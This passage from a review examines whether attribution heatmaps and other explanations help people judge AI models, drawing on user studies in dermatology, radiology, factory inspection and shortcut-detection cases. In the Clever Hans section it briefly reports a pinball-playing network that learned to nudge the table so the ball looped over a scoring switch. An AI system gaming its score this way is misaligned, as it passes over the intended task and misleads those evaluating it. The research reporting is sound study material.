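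People also had trouble reading the maps. In another of the paper's tests, 43 workers saw a map for one of two objects in a photograph and had to say which one. They were right 61.2 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4 percent with guided backpropagation, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) introduces a variant of Grad-CAM and compares the two methods using thirteen people with no knowledge of the field. For each of 250 photographs, they chose the map that best described the object. They preferred the new method by about two to one, and the paper concludes that it inspires greater trust in the model. But the experiment measured how plausible the maps looked. Both maps explained the same network, so they gave people no reason to trust it more or less.

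An experiment with text by Ribeiro and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained two classifiers to tell whether a message in an online discussion was about Christianity or atheism. The first relied heavily on accidental clues such as authors' names. It correctly classified 94.0 percent of messages from the same collection but only 57.3 percent of web pages from elsewhere. The second, trained after many of these clues had been removed, scored 88.6 and 69.0 percent. Anyone who chose by accuracy on messages from the same collection, which is the usual test, would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

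Crowd workers saw the most influential words in a handful of messages and picked the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. Most picked the right one, whether the words came from LIME or from a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes, though more did so with LIME. In another experiment, workers crossed out words they thought a classifier should not use, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without them. Three rounds took each chain of workers less than 11 minutes and made the classifier considerably more accurate on the web pages.

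Alqaraawi and colleagues object that neither experiment had a group without explanations or a test of statistical significance. The objection is fair, but people probably could not have found the accidental clues so quickly by reading messages alone. The explanations were also easier to judge than those in image tasks, because a highlighted name is obviously irrelevant to religion and does not have to be interpreted as a patch of pixels does.

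Im and colleagues tested how much an ideal map could help. They used one network that detected buses and trains and another that had learned from wrongly labelled photographs and detected cars instead. Participants judged which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 photographs and answered three questions about which one a company should use. The ideal map was artificial, and its highlighting followed simple rules that always indicated the better network. Some groups saw maps only for the practice examples, while others also saw them for the test questions.

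| Map | Correct with maps in practice only (%) | Correct with maps throughout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| Ideal map | 72.2 | 75.6 |

People without maps scored 67.8 percent, and no group differed significantly from them. This is weak evidence, because with 43 participants in seven groups the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 10 points. The score of 75.6 percent is more informative, because those participants saw maps that indicated the answer for every photograph, and people who had worked out the rules would have scored close to 100 percent. Their written comments show that they interpreted the highlighting in many different ways. Real maps follow no such simple rules, so a short introduction to heatmaps is unlikely to be enough for people to interpret them correctly.

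### Noticing a bad model

The best-known success of attributions with human users is a test from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations.

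| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

An explanation should lower trust in a bad model, as it did here. But the students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, and almost half had suspected that the model was using the snow before they saw an explanation. They also answered the same questions twice, which probably encouraged some to look for a reason to change their minds. The test didn't include a sound classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether explanations would have lowered trust in a good model too.

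In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with a model's labels and attribution maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model was sound. Others were faulty, including one that had learned to rely on the background and another that had learned from wrongly labelled photographs. The table gives the median ratings.

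| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, but the reasons they gave were overwhelmingly about its predictions, because they could see that the breed was wrong without an attribution map. Most people said the map for the model that relied on the background didn't highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended that model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from attributions and rely mainly on the predicted labels.

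That conclusion is a little too harsh in the case of the background shortcut. With two of the three methods, the median rating was two points lower than for the sound model, and many people gave the map as their reason. The maps may well have raised suspicion, as they did in the husky experiment. Ribeiro's students had an easier task, since they knew about shortcuts and had to explain how the classifier worked. But there was no group without maps, so it is unclear how much the maps added to what people could see from the labels.

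Judging a model by its labels is sensible when people can recognize a wrong label, but in high-risk work they often consult a network because they can't. A patient who sees an X-ray labeled "pneumonia" cannot check the label, and would have to rely on the attribution map far more than someone who sees a labeled photo of a dog.

### Maps that defy human logic

An attribution can also make people distrust a model that performs well. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students reviewed 40 photographs that a system had supposedly sorted into cats and dogs. The researchers had simulated the system, fixing its accuracy at 70 or 95 percent and drawing the explanations by hand. Some students saw boxes around distinguishing features such as eyes and snouts, some saw boxes around trees or plain patches of fur, and some saw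 no boxes.

Afterwards, the students predicted whether the system would be right about 50 new photographs, and estimated its accuracy. Those who had seen boxes in odd places expected significantly more mistakes than either of the other groups. They also gave significantly lower estimates of its accuracy than students who had seen no boxes. They had watched the system sort 40 easy photographs and could check every answer, but the strange explanations still affected their judgement. Students who had seen sensible boxes did not think the system was more accurate than those who had seen none.

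Nourani and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a mistake, which is true for the 40 photographs. The estimates are easier to defend as forecasts. A classifier that recognises dogs by the trees behind them may fail on a dog indoors, so someone who believes the explanation has reason to expect more errors in future. The result is therefore encouraging if the boxes are faithful, but users would lose just as much trust in a sound model whose boxes were unfaithful.

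This seems to conflict with the age-guessing experiment, where random maps had no significant effect. But the two studies measured different things. Nourani's students gave their opinion of the system, while Chu's participants decided how far to follow each guess. Nourani's students also had to rate every explanation, which made the odd ones hard to overlook. And they could sort cats and dogs without help, whereas people guessing ages were often unsure and had more reason to take advice.

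A possible remedy is to tell people how faithful each map is. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tried this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, who decided whether to recommend models that classified butterflies or chest X-rays. Each map came with a score between 0 and 1, which participants learned to read as its faithfulness. The researchers made up the maps and the scores, and told participants that all the models were 97 percent accurate.

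People who didn't know the subject tended to recommend a model when the map's faithfulness score was high and reject it when the score was low, although not all of these results were statistically significant. People who knew the subject relied on whether the map highlighted the right place. Lay users therefore seem to pay attention to a faithfulness score, but they may draw the wrong conclusion from it. A low score is a reason to disregard the map rather than reject the model, which could be excellent even if the map describes it inaccurately.

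## Experiments with clinicians and other professionals

Doctors and factory inspectors can often tell whether a heatmap highlights a sign of disease, a faulty part or nothing of interest. They might therefore benefit more from an explanation than crowd workers do, or need one less. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (*Nature Medicine*, 4 August 2026) reports a large experiment on skin disease with both lay people and physicians. The experiment included groups that saw a network's predictions without explanations.

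### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, describes two main studies. In the first, 623 lay people read a short tutorial and then decided whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, with and without a network's advice. The network was right about ten and wrong about two, which is close to its real accuracy.

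All participants saw the network's prediction and its confidence. Some saw only this, while others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, or a short explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that could process images.

The advice raised average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

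| Help | All photographs | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The heatmap's advantage over the bare prediction was 0.7 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 4.4. The heatmap also made no significant difference to how far people followed the network. People followed it more when they saw written explanations, as shown by a significantly wider gap between their results with right and wrong advice than with the bare prediction.

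Zewe's MIT news report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that a wrong prediction hurts people's accuracy more than a right one helps it. This is partly because people judged about 70 photographs in 100 correctly without help, so they had 70 right answers to lose and only 30 wrong ones to correct. If their unaided accuracy was the same whether the network was right or wrong, right advice with a heatmap corrected a net 31 percent of their wrong answers, and wrong advice spoiled a net 22 percent of their right ones. With written explanations, these figures rise to 44 and 30 percent. People resisted wrong advice a little more than right advice, but a persuasive explanation weakened their resistance to both.

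The result depends on the network's accuracy. Based on the same figures, if people responded the same way to a worse network, its advice would help them only if it was right more than about 62 percent of the time, a threshold that is nearly the same for all four kinds of help. With a network that is right 95 percent of the time, the bare prediction would add about 7 points and the written explanation about 12, but the explanation would still do the most harm whenever the network was wrong.

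Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where the advice raised accuracy by 11.1 points. On melanomas it raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. People who used this network on their own skin would have fewer false alarms but would catch hardly any more cancers.

GPT-4V received the photograph and the network's diagnosis, with instructions to give reasons for that diagnosis. It had no information about how the network had reached it, so the written explanations did not really explain the network. When the network mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This comes close to Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. Lay people found the written explanations the most persuasive kind of help. Newer language models may describe skin more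 accurately, but asking one to defend another network's answer would have the same flaw.

### Physicians with a harder task

The second study tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years of experience. They looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The main analysis covered four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. Diagnosing them from a photograph without the patient's history is very difficult. The physicians' first answer was right 11.5 percent of the time, and one of their answers was right 16.1 percent of the time.

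The network's advice raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The next table shows the percentage-point gains for each kind of help and the change in the physicians' confidence.

| Help | First answer right | Any of three answers right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 | +1.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 | +2.8 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 | +2.4 |
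| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 | +3.5 |

Zewe's report that clinicians did best with the prediction alone is true of their first answers, but they did best with the heatmap when any of their three answers counted. The differences in first answers were not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues divided the physicians among eight groups of about 19 each, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points in either direction.

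The study does not show that the heatmap raised physicians' confidence more than the prediction alone did. The increase in confidence was significant with the heatmap and not with the bare prediction, but the two increases differed by only one point, and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.569).

The one benefit of written explanations for physicians was that their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without any AI, with a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about the case.

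### Why wrong advice hardly hurt the physicians

Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by about two points at most. Xu and colleagues attribute this small effect to expertise. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall and gives the same figures for lay people as the preprint.

Expertise may well help, but this study is weak evidence that it does. The physicians' first answers were right only 11.5 percent of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who accepted all of the network's advice would have lost only about 11.5 percentage points, whereas a lay person judging moles could have lost about 70. The study can't distinguish a physician who recognizes a wrong diagnosis from one who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another.

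The physicians also resisted good advice. The network was right in about 79 percent of their cases, but their first answer was right only about 33 percent of the time after they saw its advice. They therefore put its correct diagnosis first in at most about two in five of the cases it got right. They often listed it second or third, which is a sensible way to treat a suggestion they couldn't verify from a photograph.

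Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. They called participants "deferential" if they were never right on an image that the network got wrong, and found more deferential participants among the students. But participants could also meet this definition because they lacked knowledge. Suppose a physician ignores the network, is right 11.5 percent of the time, and sees two images with wrong advice. The physician has a 0.885 × 0.885, or 78 percent, chance of missing both and being counted as deferential. Students who know less dermatology would be counted as deferential even more often, whether or not they followed the network.

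This flaw also affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. Among lay people, the deferential group's unaided accuracy was 65.8 percent and everyone else's was 72.5 percent. Some of that gap is inevitable, because less skilled people are more likely to miss the images that the network misses.

The physicians also received more accurate advice than the network would normally give. Xu and colleagues chose the images so that about 79 percent of the advice would be right, but the network's balanced accuracy on the four main diseases (the average of its accuracy on each disease) was 47.8 percent. A hospital that installed this network would get much smaller gains, and its physicians would have to resist far more wrong advice.

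### Heatmaps from a biased model

A model that uses the wrong evidence provides an obvious test of whether heatmaps are useful. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran such a test in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to assess patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included a chest X-ray, symptoms and test results, and the clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

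Some predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased ones. One biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, and the heatmaps for the biased predictions highlighted irrelevant places, such as bones. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

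| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost because of the biased model, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so heatmaps may help somewhat, but they clearly failed to restore the clinicians' accuracy. This result is more discouraging than those from crowd workers, because the clinicians knew what a diseased lung looks like and the maps did highlight the wrong places.

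These figures also give a rough estimate of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Suppose its model behaves like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. Without heatmaps, the model would do more harm than good once about 20 percent of patients received biased predictions, and heatmaps would raise that threshold to about 33 percent. This gain is useful if it is real, but a hospital would do better to find the bias before buying the model.

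In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Drew Prinster and colleagues tested two ways of explaining AI advice about chest X-rays on 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. "Local" explanations marked the important area on the patient's own film, while "global" ones compared the film with typical examples of the disease. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8 percent of the time with local explanations and 85.3 percent with global ones. When the advice was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6 and 26.1 percent.

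Physicians also spent less time considering advice with a local explanation, and they were quicker to agree with it whether the advice was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues call this quick agreement "simple trust". It saves time when the model is accurate, but it can also lead physicians to check the film less thoroughly, although marks on the film are supposed to encourage checking. The study compared two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show whether either was better than a prediction alone.

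### Experiments in which explanations helped

The clearest success for heatmaps comes from two experiments that Julian Senoner and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. In the first, 48 factory workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. All of them saw a quality score from an AI model, and half also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on good products and the accuracy on defective ones) was 88.6 percent for workers who saw only the score and 96.3 percent for those who also saw the heatmap.

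The second experiment made the same comparison with 113 radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 4.7 points. The improvements in both experiments were statistically significant, and they can be attributed to the heatmaps because the comparison groups saw the same model's predictions without heatmaps. These results show that heatmaps can help professionals on some tasks.

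Explanations have also helped dermatologists, though not in the form of ordinary heatmaps. The system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024) gives precise reasons for its diagnosis in dermatologists' own terms. In a three-phase study, dermatologists trusted this system more than conventional AI and were more confident in their diagnoses when using it. According to Xu and colleagues, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two systems. On its own, this result is a warning, because trust and confidence rose without a clear improvement in the diagnoses.

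*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, found that dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately when AI predictions came with explanations. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9 percent with predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. Each dermatologist worked under both conditions, so practice may account for some of the gain if the explanations always came second. Because the explanations came from a purpose-built system, the result supports designing models to give reasons more than adding Grad-CAM to an existing network.

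*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) tested a model that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image and shows prototypes as explanations. The model's predictions alone gave most of the benefit, reducing the average error of ten sonographers from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The effect of explanations also varied from one sonographer to another, so a hospital that looks only at the average effect could overlook clinicians who perform worse with explanations.

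*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Correct advice with annotations on the film helped the non-radiologists, but the radiologists had little to gain because they were already right in most cases. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the supposed source of the advice hardly affected how the physicians rated its quality. Each person reviewed only six cases, and the main finding concerns correct advice, so it provides little evidence about the effect of wrong annotations.

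### Bleeding on brain scans

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reported on a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The trial matches a study described in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, including other physicians and medical trainees, looked for bleeding on 50 head scans in 2023. They read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80 percent of cases.

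Yesil's main result is an odds ratio of 1.84 for diagnostic accuracy. A reader who is right 80 percent of the time without help has odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying these by 1.84 gives 7.36 to 1, or about 88 percent. That would be a large gain, but the ratio compares correct, annotated advice with no advice. It therefore combines the effect of the annotations with that of the prediction, and leaves out the cases in which the advice was wrong.

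Gaube and colleagues also report that annotated advice made readers less likely to reject correct predictions and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding. Readers rated it as more useful than the bare prediction, and less experienced readers especially liked it. It did not save significant time compared with reading alone. However, annotations like these need not be attribution maps. A network that has learned to outline bleeding can mark it directly, and the mark is then part of its answer rather than an explanation of how the network reached it.

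Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, did more damage than over-reliance. This may be partly because readers using a model that is right 80 percent of the time have four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to follow wrong advice.

The finding is useful to a hospital with an accurate model, but it isn't a general reason to worry less about over-reliance. A hospital should also consider the consequences of each kind of mistake, since missing a bleed can do far more harm than ordering an unnecessary second scan.

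### What separates the successes from the failures

Some of the disagreement disappears when every explanation is compared with the same thing, a prediction without one.

| Experiment | Participants | Explanation | Difference from prediction alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | 48 factory workers | Heatmap | +7.7, significant |
| Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists | Heatmap | +4.7, significant |
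| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | 76 dermatologists | Purpose-built reasons | +2.8, significant |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | 457 hospital clinicians | Heatmap | +2.3, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | Grad-CAM | +0.7, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 physicians, first answer | Grad-CAM | −4.2, not significant |

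In the last row, physicians with heatmaps gained 21.6 points over working alone, but 4.2 points less than physicians who saw only the prediction. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 21.6-point gain, but a study that compares explained advice with no advice mostly measures how good the model is.

The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to show why the first two rows are so much better than the rest. The most likely reason is that a factory worker can check what the heatmap highlights. If it marks one spot on a circuit board, the worker can look there and see whether the part is defective. A radiologist can likewise look again at a marked patch of lung and may find a lesion that was easy to miss. The heatmap saves them a search, and they can justify their judgment by what they see.

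In the skin study, the rash was in plain view, and the difficulty was deciding which disease had caused it. A heatmap over the rash doesn't answer that question. The patients with respiratory failure posed a similar problem, because heart failure and pneumonia can both make the lungs look cloudy on an X-ray, and a clinician has to consider the image together with the patient's history. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued more generally in 2023 that explanations rarely improve decisions unless they help people verify the answer. The brain scan results also fit this argument, since a reader can inspect a marked bleed, and the annotations helped most on difficult scans with bleeding.

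If this is right, a heatmap can be useful without being very faithful, because it can direct an inspector to a real defect even if the network relied on something else. A faithful map can also fail to help people judge a model's reasoning, which is quite a different task from checking a spot for a defect. The maps for Jabbour's biased model exposed its use of irrelevant evidence, but the clinicians still followed many of its predictions. Perhaps they had no time to wonder why a bone was highlighted, or assumed that the model had detected something they had missed.

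This explanation doesn't fit the results of Prinster's study, where physicians could check the area marked on the film but still did badly when the advice was wrong. A mark helps people confirm that something is there, but it doesn't show them what the model has overlooked elsewhere, and may even draw their attention away from it. This weakness has little effect in experiments where the model seldom makes mistakes, and none where all the advice is correct.

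Participants' skill also affects how much an explanation can help them. People who are nearly always right, like the radiologists in the 2023 X-ray experiment, have little room to improve, and people who know very little cannot check an explanation. Gains seem most likely for people between these extremes, who can recognise the right answer after overlooking it, but this remains a guess because the experiments used such different tasks.

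### Deciding before seeing the advice

A hospital could also require radiologists to record a diagnosis before seeing the network's answer, which could prevent that answer from shaping what they notice. Xu and colleagues tested the order of these steps. Half of their groups decided first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The others saw the advice from the start, then reviewed their answer with the advice hidden.

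The order had no significant effect on final accuracy in either group. Lay people who decided first were 0.5 points more accurate, and physicians who decided first were 2.0 points less accurate. The physicians' result is compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 5.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians make their own decision before seeing the advice, because showing the advice first increased the share of participants who deferred to it. The share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, when the advice came with written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in physicians' resistance to deferring. But the increase among lay people was not significant once the researchers controlled for other differences, and the preprint's supplementary analysis found no significant effect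 of order among physicians either. The recommendation is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it is thin.

Deciding first may also have a drawback. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee scans, spinal X-rays and heart traces. All made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, which raised their accuracy by only 2 points on average. By the paper's measure, their reliance on the advice was appropriate well under half the time, and ignoring it was a more common problem than following it too readily.

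People who commit to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so deciding before they see the model's advice protects them from wrong advice but could also make them ignore good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show that the order was the cause. The best order probably depends on the model. Deciding first makes more sense when the model is often wrong or when nobody has tested it on the hospital's own patients, and less when it is far more accurate than the people using it.

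### Pooled results

Individual experiments differ in their participants, tasks and models, so researchers have also combined their results. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published the largest such analysis of human-AI teams in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. It covers 370 effects measured in 106 experiments with lay people and professionals.

People working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This loss occurred mainly when the AI was better than the people, and the team tended to beat both when the people were better. Xu's lay participants fit this pattern, since they reached 75.8 percent accuracy with advice from a network that was 83.3 percent accurate.

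Vaccaro and colleagues also examined whether explanations changed the teams' performance and found no significant effect. In a smaller analysis in 2022, Max Schemmer and colleagues studied explanations more directly. They found that people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people without AI, but not significantly better than people who saw only the AI's predictions.

These averages combine heatmaps, highlighted words, written reasons and other explanations, across tasks where people can check the highlighted spot and tasks where they can't. A benefit confined to one kind of task, such as factory inspection, would barely change them. They do mean that a hospital shouldn't expect an explanation to improve decisions by default, and that a developer who promises an improvement should have tested it on the task in question.

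In 2025, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a significant but moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. They concluded that explainability is only one of several sources of trust. The result agrees with Chanda's study, in which dermatologists trusted the system more when its output came with explanations. It doesn't show that the extra trust was warranted, and if the model was as biased as Jabbour's, higher trust would count against the explanation.

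## Case reports and use in practice

Experiments with users measure the average effect of many explanations, so they would barely detect a rarer benefit, in which a developer uses a single attribution map to find a fault that would have affected thousands of people. Two such discoveries are well known.

### The horse and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two systems that recognised 20 kinds of object in photographs, such as horses, cars and aeroplanes. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.) One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that uses statistics about small patches of an image. Both recognised horses accurately on the usual test photographs.

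The researchers then drew maps for both systems with layer-wise relevance propagation. The network's map highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map concentrated on the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the photograph's source. The collection contained 9,963 photographs, and about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the tag helped the classifier there too, and the accuracy figures did not reveal the problem.

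Two edits confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag, as the map had indicated. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The map alone could not prove that the classifier relied on the tag, because the tests with planted shortcuts showed that maps can highlight a tag almost as strongly in a network that ignores it. It also didn't explain why a tag should indicate a horse, and finding that out required looking through the collection. Nor could a map of one photograph show what the classifier relied on in horse pictures without a tag. To cover those, Lapuschkin and colleagues used software to group the maps of all the horse pictures by similarity. It found four groups, in which the classifier relied on the horse and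 rider, on wooden hurdles, on tags in upright pictures, or on tags in wide ones.

The same grouping also exposed a fault in the network that had looked sound. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of other photographs. Aeroplane pictures mostly got a plain blue border from the sky, and the network had learned to use that border to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 categories. Once the grouping revealed it, they changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

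In a third example, a network had learned to play a pinball video game, and its maps gradually stopped highlighting the flippers. When the researchers watched those games, they saw the network nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. The maps were a useful prompt to look at the games, but anyone watching could have seen the trick without them.

### COVID-19 and the edges of the film

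In 2020, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, while the X-rays of patients without it came from a collection of 112,120 at one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, separated the two groups perfectly.

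The networks did well on new films from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on films from Spain. This gave the researchers strong evidence of a fault without relying on any attribution map. They still needed to know which features the networks were using.

The researchers computed maps with expected gradients, using films of patients without COVID-19 as the reference inputs. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side and, in other films, arrows, image edges or the diaphragm. In one film of a patient with COVID-19, the map was most intense in the bottom corners.

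DeGrave and colleagues tested two of these suspected cues by editing films. They swapped the side markers between a film with COVID-19 and one without, and in another film they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the COVID-19 films. They compared the effect of each edit with that of 1,000 random patches of the same size. The paper gives the effects as changes in log odds, which the table converts into odds.

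| Change to the film | Network's odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 film gets the other film's marker | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Film without COVID-19 gets the other film's marker | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

The random patches are an important control because pasting anything into a film might change the network's output. These figures come from individual films, so they show that a marker can have a very large effect, but not how often it determines the output.

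The maps also did not show how much of the networks' accuracy came from real signs of disease. A highlighted lung might mean that the network had detected an infection or only a difference in exposure between the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance reflected disease, because half of it disappeared in Spain and some of the remainder probably came from shortcuts that work in both places, such as the patient's position. They inferred this rather than measuring it, but they did rule out some other explanations. Simpler models lost as much performance, for example, and so did the original networks when only films with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

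Shortcuts that work at both hospitals are also the best argument for using maps, because a map might reveal them and a test at the second hospital can't. But a map can only reveal a shortcut that has a location, and some don't. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* reports that positive and negative films in COVIDx, a widely available collection, differed in sharpness and contrast. The researchers found this by checking whether networks built to detect one such property could tell the two groups apart. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) likewise recommends checking the films before training, and names shortcuts as a major reason why early research on COVID-19 produced so few clinically usable models.

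### Why the cases give no success rate

These cases show that maps can lead people to real faults, but not how often this happens, because nobody writes a paper about a fault that the maps missed and nobody found another way. The same 20 published discoveries could come from 25 faulty networks, with the maps exposing 80 percent of the faults, or from 1,000 faulty networks, with the maps exposing 2 percent.

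False alarms probably go unreported too. A developer who spends a week investigating a highlighted corner of an image and finds nothing wrong has little to publish. Without those cases, no one can say how much work a hospital would have to do for each real fault it found.

The aeroplane border is a rare known case of a team missing a problem when it first analysed attribution maps. The team found it only because it analysed the same maps again with better tools. The people in these cases could also see the training data, compare thousands of maps, edit the images and run the model again, which a radiologist cannot do. The cases therefore support giving attributions to developers and auditors much more than they support showing a single heatmap to a doctor.

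### What organisations did with explanations

Developers were already the main users of feature attribution in the late 2010s. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Feature attribution was by far the most common kind of explanation, and engineers mostly used it to debug their own models. Of the eight uses described in detail, five served engineers, three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts or content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

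The interviewees gave several reasons for this. Some explanations took too long to compute while a user waited, and others risked revealing private data. Organisations often hadn't decided what an explanation was for, and one researcher felt that explanations were sometimes produced only to meet a requirement. Explanations often contradicted what experts in the field believed, partly because the models had learned accidental patterns.

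Engineers could use such disagreements to find faults. But some organisations had experts check the explanations before users saw them, and treated the experts' judgement as the correct answer. This favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. If a loan model relied on an accidental pattern, a faithful explanation would look wrong to the expert and might never reach the loan officer. In the three uses outside engineering, explanations were judged by completeness, which doesn't rule out misleading ones.

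Most of the organisations that described their explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit concerned with responsible practice, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most organisations.

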